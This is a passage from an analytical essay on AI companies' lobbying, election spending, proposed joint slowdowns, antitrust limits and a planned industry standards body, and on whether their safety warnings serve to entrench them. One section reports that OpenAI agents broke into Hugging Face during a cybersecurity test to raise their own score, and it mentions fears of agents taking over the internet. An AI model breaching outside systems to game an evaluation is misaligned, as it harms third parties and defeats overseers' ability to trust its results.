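Other large companies disagreed. IBM's representative, who testified beside Altman, wanted rules for particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Google told the Commerce Department in June that it preferred to leave AI to existing agencies. In October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. Meta was giving its models away at the time, so it had its own reasons to oppose licensing.

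Congress never created the agency. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" for America's lead if companies needed government approval to release powerful models. By then DeepSeek had shown that a rival could nearly match the best models at lower cost, so OpenAI had more to gain from a barrier to competitors than it had in 2023. OpenAI may have given up on the agency because the Trump administration was hostile to AI regulation, though it could have done so without Altman arguing against the idea.

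### What they told European officials

OpenAI had already been asking European officials for lighter rules. In September 2022, it sent them a paper arguing that GPT-3, then its best-known language model, was not in itself a high-risk system under the draft AI Act. *Time* obtained the paper through a freedom of information request and published it in June 2023, a month after Altman's Senate testimony. Between the testimony and the publication, Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act, but he took the remark back within days.

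According to *Time*, Google and Microsoft had also lobbied to put the strictest duties on companies that use AI for risky tasks rather than on developers of general-purpose models. Mensch made almost the same argument for Mistral in November 2023. So the American incumbents and the French entrant both opposed the kind of rule that, in Mensch's view, favours incumbents.

Google also raised a more technical objection. Its submission on the draft Act, cited in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025), recommended techniques that protect privacy by hiding or scattering personal data. Google said these techniques would make it difficult to show that training data met the Act's requirements, or to give officials direct access to the data.

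After the Act passed, most of the companies accepted it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose models in 2025. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The signatures are weak evidence of what the companies had wanted, because the duties were already law.

### From SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that proposed binding safety rules. OpenAI wrote in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and drive companies out of California, and that the federal government should deal with the risks it addressed. Two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once a legislature proposed it. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*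 describes large parts of the industry fighting even this narrow bill "with all their might".

Meta had a clear reason to oppose SB 1047, which would have been hardest on developers that publish their models' weights. OpenAI and Google kept their strongest models closed, so the bill might have given them an advantage over Meta and over start-ups that built on Meta's models. But it would also have exposed OpenAI and Google to new liabilities, and they apparently cared more about those.

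In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators made several changes. It wanted the state to act mainly after a developer had caused harm, instead of enforcing detailed rules beforehand, and it opposed creating a new state agency. After legislators made some of the changes, Amodei told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill a month later.

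The companies disagreed less once the bills became milder. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not formally oppose SB 53, but it asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code or an agreement with the federal government. That would have made the state law almost redundant for OpenAI. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose backers include Google, lobbied against the bill. Meta called the law a positive step after it passed.

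When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that the bill was too broad and that its fines could endanger smaller companies. Alex Bores, who co-wrote the bill, replied that it did not cover small companies. In December, after Governor Hochul negotiated a narrower version, both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it and called for a federal law.

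### The push to override state laws

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. In the same submission, it proposed restrictions on Chinese models. Google also wanted federal law to replace the states' rules. Two months later the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, and the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were urging the Senate to agree. The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1.

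Amodei had campaigned against the moratorium. In the *New York Times* he called it too blunt and proposed a national law requiring frontier developers to publish their safety policies. He accepted that such a law could then replace the states' rules. Anthropic and its competitors therefore disagreed less about who should regulate AI than about whether anyone should regulate it before a national law passed.

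In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The California law has stayed in force, however.

The campaign to override state laws is difficult to explain as an attempt to raise rivals' costs. Registering and reporting separately in many states costs a medium-sized company about as much as a large one, so a leader that wanted to burden its challengers would do better to leave the state laws in place. A strict enough federal law could still protect the leaders, but OpenAI and Google were asking for one less strict than the state laws it would replace.

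### The lobbying budgets

American companies must report how much they spend on lobbying the federal government and which subjects they raise, but not which side they take.

| Company | Binding rules it has supported | Rules it has opposed or tried to weaken | Reported federal lobbying in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licences for the most capable models in 2023, an idea it later rejected; the final RAISE Act | Parts of the EU AI Act, SB 1047, separate state laws | $2.22 million in the first half |
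| Anthropic | SB 53, the final RAISE Act, a federal transparency law | Parts of SB 1047 | $3.53 million in the first half |
| Google | Regulation by existing agencies | Parts of the EU AI Act, SB 1047, separate state laws | About $6.5 million in the first half |
| Meta | SB 53, once it had passed | SB 1047, the EU's Code of Practice, separate state laws | $5.9 million in the third quarter alone |
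| Microsoft | Licences for models and data centres in 2023 | Parts of the EU AI Act, separate state laws | About $5 million in the first half |

The first-half figures come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a summary of reporting by the *Financial Times*. OpenAI nearly doubled its spending and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that Anthropic spent more than the chipmaker Nvidia in the second quarter. The Meta figure, the highest of any large technology company that quarter, comes from Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

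The *Financial Times* described the companies as trying to limit regulation and influence the rules on data centres and advanced models. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) links a further rise in spending in the third quarter to criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation. But Anthropic spent more than OpenAI while publicly supporting stricter laws, so higher spending does not necessarily mean more opposition to regulation. The totals also include lobbying on subjects that have little to do with safety, such as electricity for data centres, government contracts and, since the calls for a slowdown in September 2026, antitrust law.

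### Opposite sides in the 2026 elections

Election spending shows the disagreement between the companies more clearly. Two networks of super PACs spent heavily on AI issues in the 2026 US midterm elections. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. One network received money from OpenAI's president, and the other received money from people at Anthropic.

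Leading the Future started in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna also gave $25 million. Brockman later cancelled a second $25 million gift, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026).

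Public First started a few months later to oppose it. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups involved in AI politics, reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to the associated nonprofit, more than eleven times what it spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be spent on elections. This condition matters less than it seems to, because a group that receives money for its other work can spend more of its remaining funds on campaigns. Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network's election effort.

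The two networks fought hardest over Bores, who ran for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. OpenAI had welcomed the final RAISE Act, which Bores co-wrote, six months earlier, yet its president, Brockman, was one of the biggest donors to the campaign against him. Brockman gave the money personally. Others at OpenAI disagreed with him, and Gage notes that some employees helped fund a group allied with Public First.

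Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI developers and a few leading executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms. The groups spent less than half of that on congressional races. Gage reports $72.3 million, of which $27.9 million came from groups that want light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules. The $44.4 million includes spending by groups funded by technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, so not all of it came from Anthropic's side of the industry. The writer Molly White puts the total at $79 million.

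Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it spent money on. Most of the Democrats that Public First backed won, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in the same election, so it is hard to tell whether the spending changed anything. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Gage says one of Leading the Future's arguments is that regulation entrenches incumbents. Brockman has funded the group's campaign even though he is president of OpenAI, the best-known incumbent. If he believed that safety rules would protect OpenAI from competitors, and cared mainly about its profits, he would have had reason to fund supporters of those rules instead.

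### What experts said in early 2024

Research on AI lobbying is mostly consistent with this record, though several of the studies are weaker than they look from their numbers. Wei and colleagues' study is the most useful for the first premise because they asked people who had watched the policy process what companies wanted. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. At the time, none of them worked for a company that develops general-purpose models.

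Most did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. When they described what capture might look like, the majority feared weak rules or none. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, self-regulation in place of law, and moving duties from model developers to the businesses that use the models. One pointed to attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by raising its computing threshold and widening the exemption for open-source models.

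The use of AI policy to affect competition came up in only three interviews, and in two of them the expert was sceptical. One, an executive at a think tank, said AI companies were not yet trying to build barriers through regulation because they had not turned their products into successful businesses. The other was the economist who doubted that regulatory barriers matter compared with billion-dollar training runs.

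The first of these arguments is weaker now, because OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth nearly $1 trillion by September 2026 and so have a market position to defend. The economist's doubt has held up better for the most expensive models, which now cost even more, than for cheap followers such as DeepSeek. The interviews took place before the companies had taken sides on SB 1047, SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and before the election campaigns. One expert correctly predicted that political donations would become more important.

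The interviews also provide some support for the entrenchment claim. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them little while forcing competitors to match them. Another interviewee thought that a company may support regulation when its competitors are doing something unpopular. Wei and colleagues also say that many companies that favour regulation in public support it much less in private, as OpenAI did in Europe.

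Seventeen interviews can't establish how often companies do any of these things. The researchers found the experts partly through referrals and their own contacts, and the answers are informed opinions about meetings that mostly took place in private.

### Counting capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms that companies use to influence regulation, including lobbying, private meetings, hiring former officials and playing down risks. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. About half of the articles also contained an argument that served to justify the companies' influence. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15.

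Companies that wanted strict rules would be unlikely to use these arguments, so the study seems to be evidence against the first premise. But its count can't show that companies rarely exaggerate danger or ask for tough rules to burden their rivals, because the list of mechanisms has no separate entry for that practice. A reader who came across such a case would probably have filed it under lobbying.

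The choice of articles also affected the result. Twenty-five came from a collection that researchers had compiled on regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters articles from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, during international AI summits or negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first group and 3 per cent of the second. The Reuters articles predate the passage of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, as well as the midterms.

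Two people read each of the 100 articles separately, then settled their differences by discussion. Before the discussion, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Exact matches are hard to achieve with 27 mechanisms to choose from, but the number of articles with no overlap suggests that the categories were hard to apply. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how far capture has gone, so their call to treat it as an emergency goes well beyond what a count of news articles can support.

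### Safety as an argument against regulation

Yew and Judge argue that companies can use safety work to avoid binding rules. A developer designs tests for dangerous capabilities, publishes the results and promises to take precautions if a model crosses a certain threshold. Legislators see that a system already exists and that its designers understand it best, so they leave the matter to voluntary standards or wait for the science to mature.

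One of Yew and Judge's examples is Anthropic's response to SB 1047, in which the company wrote that the young science of testing AI was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had likewise told the American government in 2023 to help the science of testing develop. Both companies could have been right about the state of the science. Yew and Judge describe what the argument can achieve, but they do not measure how often it has changed a law, or claim that the tests are useless or the companies insincere.

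Their account is almost the reverse of the entrenchment claim. In both, a company talks about danger for commercial advantage, but in their account the advantage comes from avoiding regulation. This fits OpenAI's conduct on SB 1047 better than the entrenchment claim does. It also fits Anthropic's position in 2024, but not its support for SB 53 a year later.

In a 2026 study, Leach analysed six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. Five of the nine witnesses at the first three hearings, including Altman and Amodei, represented technology companies. Leach found three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators often repeated: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must stay ahead of China. All three support light rules better than strict ones. At a later hearing, for example, Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed a pause in development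 because he did not think it would happen. But Leach identified the themes by reading the transcripts, so the study cannot show that the senators got these ideas from the witnesses.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments sent to federal agencies on 40 AI proposals. Universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length. Businesses might be expected to cite an unusually large amount of research if they were using their expertise to overwhelm officials. Tran and colleagues conclude that the comments alone offer little sign of companies capturing regulators through information. They did not record what each comment asked for, so the study cannot show whether businesses wanted stricter rules. Companies can also lobby in private meetings, where they need not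 cite anything.

### Could a company fight most rules and want a few?

A critic can accept this whole record and still make the entrenchment claim. A company that wanted to hurt its rivals would fight the rules that mainly hurt itself and support the few that hurt its competitors more, as Salop and Scheffman's theory predicts. A long list of laws it opposed would therefore not be evidence against the claim.

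The reply is logically sound, but critics still have to name the rules they mean, because a company could never clear itself if supporting a law and opposing it both counted as evidence of bad faith.

The licences that OpenAI and Microsoft proposed in 2023 are the obvious candidates for rules that would keep out competitors. They would have created a serious barrier to entry, and Altman gave his safety warnings as the reason for his proposal. But he asked for exemptions for small developers, and he later rejected licensing even though OpenAI faced stronger competition by then. Microsoft's plan to license data centres looks more suspicious, since it would have covered a market in which Microsoft was already a leader. But Microsoft has been much less prominent than OpenAI or Anthropic in warning of catastrophe.

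OpenAI's proposal to restrict Chinese models fits the pattern better, because it would have hurt low-priced competitors and placed almost no burden on OpenAI. However, OpenAI justified it mainly by the Chinese government's influence and the risk to users' data, so it sought protection through a different kind of warning. Anthropic's safety argument and commercial interests do coincide in its push for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China. Amodei says that an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI would be a grave danger, and fewer chips would also slow down Anthropic's Chinese rivals. The limits would not hold back Mistral, which can buy the chips.

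### How Anthropic differs

The first premise fits Anthropic better than it fits the other companies. Anthropic warns of catastrophe, supports laws meant to prevent it, opposed the moratorium on state laws and has given $40 million to a group that campaigns for regulation. Mensch said in June 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted regulation to stop competitors from catching up, but the two companies have very different records on regulation.

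The laws that Anthropic has supported are still mild. SB 53 mostly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and Anthropic first published its own in 2023. This matches the pattern that the former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues, in which a company turns its own practice into law. Anthropic gave a different reason, saying that without a legal duty, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety work and publish less about it. Laufer and colleagues' model has a similar result, in which a rule helps companies keep a promise that none would otherwise rely on. Both explanations could be true, and neither requires a competitor to leave the market.

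This sort of rule would also do little to weaken Anthropic's main competitors. OpenAI and Google had similar frameworks before SB 53 and could pay for new paperwork as easily as Anthropic could. A rule would have to be much more expensive, or cover much smaller companies, to weaken a competitor.

Anthropic has proposed covering somewhat smaller companies. In July 2025 it published a plan for a federal transparency law, which it suggested might apply to developers with about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in yearly spending on research and investment. The $100 million threshold would have covered Mistral by early 2026, so it could be cited as an example of a rule aimed at a growing challenger. But in September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, whose $500 million threshold left Mistral out.

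## Would a joint slowdown or an industry oversight body protect the leaders?

In September 2026 the leading developers began to publicly discuss possible agreements among themselves, as well as what governments should require of them. Several of their chief executives wanted to improve AI models more slowly, and three companies were planning a body to set safety standards for the most capable models.

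A joint slowdown or an industry oversight body could protect the leaders, but in a different way from a costly law, which helps incumbents when entrants can't afford to obey it. If all the leaders slow down together, none has to worry about falling behind the others, and each can spend less on research. If they write a standard for the whole industry, they can choose one they already meet.

A joint slowdown and a common standard may also hurt different groups. When competitors agree to improve their products more slowly, their customers lose, but a company outside the agreement normally gains because it can catch up. A common standard, however, can directly hurt companies that had no part in writing it.

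### The events of September 2026

The calls for a slowdown followed an accident in which a group of OpenAI's agents, during a cybersecurity test, broke into Hugging Face to try to raise their own score. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI then paused its model training, and Altman said the industry might have to control its pace. In July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 employees of the leading companies asked the American government to help develop ways to slow automated AI development.

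Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September. He argued that AI was increasingly building its own successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, as badly behaved as OpenAI's, could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
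2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman quickly agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, posted "Dario is right". Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law.

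On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports. The talks had started before Amodei's essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On the same day Mistral accused its competitors of seeking rules that would favour them, and other European developers also objected to the calls for a slowdown. Four consumers filed an antitrust suit on 18 September.

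At the end of the month, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### Who gains when development slows?

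Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a challenger that normally progresses at the same speed, and a slowdown then lasts a year.

| Arrangement | Position at the end of the year |
|---|---|
| No slowdown | Leader six months ahead |
| Everyone stops | Leader six months ahead |
| Everyone moves at half speed | Leader ahead by the same amount of progress, which now takes twelve months to cover |
| Only the leader moves at half speed | Level |
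| Only the leader stops | Challenger six months ahead |

A shared speed limit benefits the leader most, because the challenger needs twice as long to match the leader's current model and the leader can charge more in the meantime. In practice, challengers also learn from the leaders' published methods and products, so they might slow down somewhat even if only the leaders had agreed to.

A limit on capability, unlike a limit on speed, helps the challenger catch up. If nobody may release a model above a certain level until it passes safety tests, the leader waits at that level while the challenger approaches at full speed, reaching it after six months in this example. A leader that mainly wanted to protect its position would therefore prefer a limit on everyone's speed.

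Amodei's first essay contains both ideas. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that the models were safe, which resembles a limit on capability. His second step, limiting the rate of progress, is closer to a common speed limit. He said that pacing did not mean halting training, and that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His main proposal was therefore for the leaders to slow down together. The only thing Anthropic promised to do alone was admit evaluators, which does not in itself slow its research.

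A company protecting its lead would propose a joint slowdown, but so would one that was genuinely afraid of AI. If a single developer stops and the others carry on, another company, perhaps a less careful one, will still build the dangerous models. Anthropic's research institute made this argument in June 2026 and said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic is currently winning the race whose pace Amodei wants to control. Anthropic's lead is a good reason to let someone else decide the pace, but it doesn't settle whether Amodei is sincere.

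If the proposed limits covered only companies at the frontier, Mistral could keep working at full speed and catch up, so it should have welcomed them. Its opposition makes more commercial sense if it expected the limits to spread to companies behind the leaders, or to apply to Mistral as soon as it reached the frontier.

Chinese developers pose a greater problem for the leaders, because a slowdown in democratic countries would help Chinese developers catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wanted the United States to try to coordinate with China while keeping its export controls. He openly wants to preserve the American lead, which he considers necessary to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first.

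### What the law lets competitors agree

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, which lawyers call the rule of reason. But they condemn some agreements outright, including agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a joint pause as a limit on output, because the developers would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

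Safety might not be an acceptable defence even under the rule of reason. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition benefits the public, and an industry may not decide otherwise for itself. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause that prevented a catastrophe, but a developer would risk years of litigation to find out.

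The legal risk also depends on how firmly the developers commit themselves. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would stop work on it and notify the others, who would then stop work on similar models until the developer had dealt with the danger. According to Felstead, the legal risk is small if each company decides for itself whether to pause, and much greater if the companies sign a contract with one another. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend. But the terms that make a pause effective, such as verification and penalties for cheating, also help to prove that the companies made an agreement.

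*Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on 18 September, alleges that a joint slowdown agreement already exists. The plaintiffs want triple damages from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, and a court order against them. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, as Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. It cites Amodei's remark about needing a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. The complaint does not allege that their safety concerns are fake.

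The public statements may not be enough to prove an agreement. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," but that statement doesn't specify a speed, date or model. Executives can share an opinion without promising each other to act on it. The companies' private talks could matter more. OpenAI has confirmed that it worked with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. If the suit survives early attempts to dismiss it, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents. Such documents showed why AT&T required its protective boxes, and they could reveal more about the AI companies' motives than anything now public. But antitrust class actions often take years.

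### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that competitors could discuss safety without breaking the law. According to Constantin, he said that governments only had to permit the discussions, not join them. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse" and propose another way to structure safety talks.

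In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. A 2004 law also protects registered standards organisations from triple damages, but not the companies that take part in them.

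Whether AI companies need an antitrust waiver to cooperate depends largely on what they want to discuss. Developers can share a method for testing models, or warn each other about a security flaw, without limiting what they sell, and a court would probably judge such cooperation under the rule of reason. Official guidance could remove most of the remaining doubt. Companies have a much stronger case for needing a waiver to agree on the pace of development, but such an agreement is also the most likely to harm customers.

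A waiver from the US government would not protect the companies everywhere. Constantin points out that the EU abolished individual exemptions from its competition rules in 2004, and that it informally protects standards agreed between competitors only if they concern sustainability.

Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution, though unlikely soon. If Congress required developers to stop at a certain level of capability, they would be obeying a law instead of making a private agreement. Amodei moved in this direction in November, when he outlined legislation with independent audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. OpenAI also says, in *a blueprint for a federal framework*, that no single company should decide how fast AI advances. But legislation could bind challengers as well as leaders, so its effect on competition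 would again depend on which companies it covered.

### Joint lobbying and the conduit vote

Companies can legally ask for such legislation together. In the 1950s a group of American railways paid for a publicity campaign against long-distance trucks, partly through organisations that appeared independent, and the truckers sued. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid companies to seek laws together, even if they hope to destroy their competitors.

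Four years later, *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* extended this protection to joint efforts to influence officials. A small coal company had accused a union and large coal producers of persuading the Secretary of Labor to set a minimum wage that small producers could not afford. The combined rule, known as the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, does not protect a sham, such as a series of baseless legal objections that a company files only to delay a competitor.

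The coal case closely matches the entrenchment claim because it concerned large firms seeking a rule that would raise their rivals' costs. If AI companies are doing the same, their lobbying is still lawful, so it is no evidence of good motives that no court has punished them for it.

The protection has limits when companies influence a private body instead of a government. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the National Electrical Code, which many governments adopt as law. A private association of firefighters, manufacturers, insurers and others publishes the code. In 1980 one of the association's panels approved plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, but the members still had to accept the change at their annual meeting.

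Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal to allow plastic conduit. They spent more than $100,000 on membership fees and other costs, and used walkie-talkies and hand signals to direct the voting. The proposal failed by 394 to 390. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, sued. A jury found that the steel makers had broken none of the association's rules but had subverted its procedure, and awarded Indian Head $3.8 million in damages, tripled by law.

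Allied argued that influencing the code amounted to petitioning the governments that adopted it. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the association was private and included people with a financial interest in restricting competition. The damages also covered only the harm the code itself did in the market, not harm from governments adopting it. The judges said Allied could have lobbied governments directly or presented accurate scientific evidence to the association, but could not fill the meeting with voters who shared its interest in keeping plastic out.

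### A standards body run by the leaders

The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would also be private. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that it would operate without government oversight and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

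According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of that reporting, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting incidents and decide who is qualified to audit developers. It would also turn the companies' voluntary promises into detailed standards. The planners had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, as a centre in the Commerce Department already does.

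The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who on 14 July proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overrule its decisions, but nobody would have these powers over SAFA as planned.

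The three companies had originally hoped to create a framework with the government, and the White House had drafted an order. The work stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new regulation, and officials told the three to agree on standards first. This weakens any suspicion that they invented SAFA to escape public oversight, though SAFA would leave them with the power to write the standards.

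At first SAFA would mainly burden its founders. The planners did not expect to assess Meta or most open-weight developers in the first round, but SAFA could include them once their models reached a level of capability that SAFA itself would define. Some people in the industry already fear that SAFA could become a barrier to entry, and that open-weight developers would have little say in its standards. For example, a rule that developers must be able to withdraw a released model would exclude open-weight developers.

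No law would require a company to follow SAFA's standards, but large customers and insurers might insist on them. If Illinois accepted only SAFA-approved auditors for its yearly audits, SAFA's private standards would gain legal force.

*Allied Tube* gives challengers some protection against such a body, but only after they have been harmed. Indian Head lost the vote in 1980 and did not finally win its case until 1988. SAFA could prevent much of the danger by giving smaller developers and independent experts real votes, publishing the evidence for each requirement, and allowing any method that makes a model equally safe. AT&T's insistence on its protective boxes would have violated that last rule.

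### Private regulators licensed by government

Another way to use the industry's expertise would keep the companies out of the regulator altogether. The law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the required results, such as a maximum acceptable risk that a model helps someone build a weapon. It would then license private regulators, and every developer the law covered would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to achieve the results. The government would check their work and could revoke their licences.

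Clark published an early version of his plan with Hadfield in 2019, while he worked at OpenAI, and later co-founded Anthropic. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Clark has a stake in how governments regulate his company, but his plan would give Anthropic less control over the standards than SAFA would, since the government would set the goals and competing regulators would choose the methods.

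Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary version in 2025. Developers that accepted supervision by a licensed private body would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers misusing their models. The body's approval could also help a small developer win customers. But protection from lawsuits is worth most to companies with many customers, and a high fixed fee for supervision would again burden challengers more than leaders.

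In both versions the developers pay the regulators, which creates a risk of capture. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly paid credit-rating agencies to rate mortgage investments and could switch to a more generous agency. The agencies gave top ratings to many investments that later collapsed. A private AI regulator could be even more dependent on its clients, because there are so few frontier developers. If three of them each provided 30 per cent of its income, it would have a strong incentive not to offend any of them.

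Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to catch lenient regulators. Officials would need enough expertise to recognise a weak test, and they often lack it. American antitrust law also requires real supervision when a state gives power to people in the industry. North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of practising dentists, tried to stop other businesses from whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the board was not immune from antitrust law because the state had not actively supervised it.

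The government could make the regulators less dependent on developers by collecting the fees itself and assigning a regulator to each developer. Developers could then no longer choose a lenient regulator, but regulators would also stop competing for their business, and that competition was supposed to make regulators cheaper and better.

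## Do the warnings come from commercial interest?

The last premise of the entrenchment claim is that the companies warn of danger to protect themselves from rivals. Internal documents revealed AT&T's reasons for its protective boxes, but no similar documents about an AI company's lobbying have become public. The accusers therefore argue mostly from what the companies could gain. Their opponents point to what the people giving the warnings said before they had anything to gain, and to what some of them have since given up.

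### The accusers of 2023

Three weeks after Altman asked the Senate for licences, the investor Marc Andreessen published an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, and said the bootleggers were chief executives who would profit from a cartel of government-approved AI suppliers. Andreessen's firm makes its money from start-ups, which licences would have hindered, and six months later it led a funding round for Mistral. It had also bought shares in OpenAI, so his interests were mixed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a rebuttal, mainly about whether AI systems could come to have dangerous goals, which doesn't depend on the motives of chief executives.

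In October Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and co-founder of the Google Brain laboratory, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI. He said they were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" and that lobbyists used this fear to argue for harmful laws. Ng runs a fund that sets up AI companies, and such companies benefit from cheap open models.

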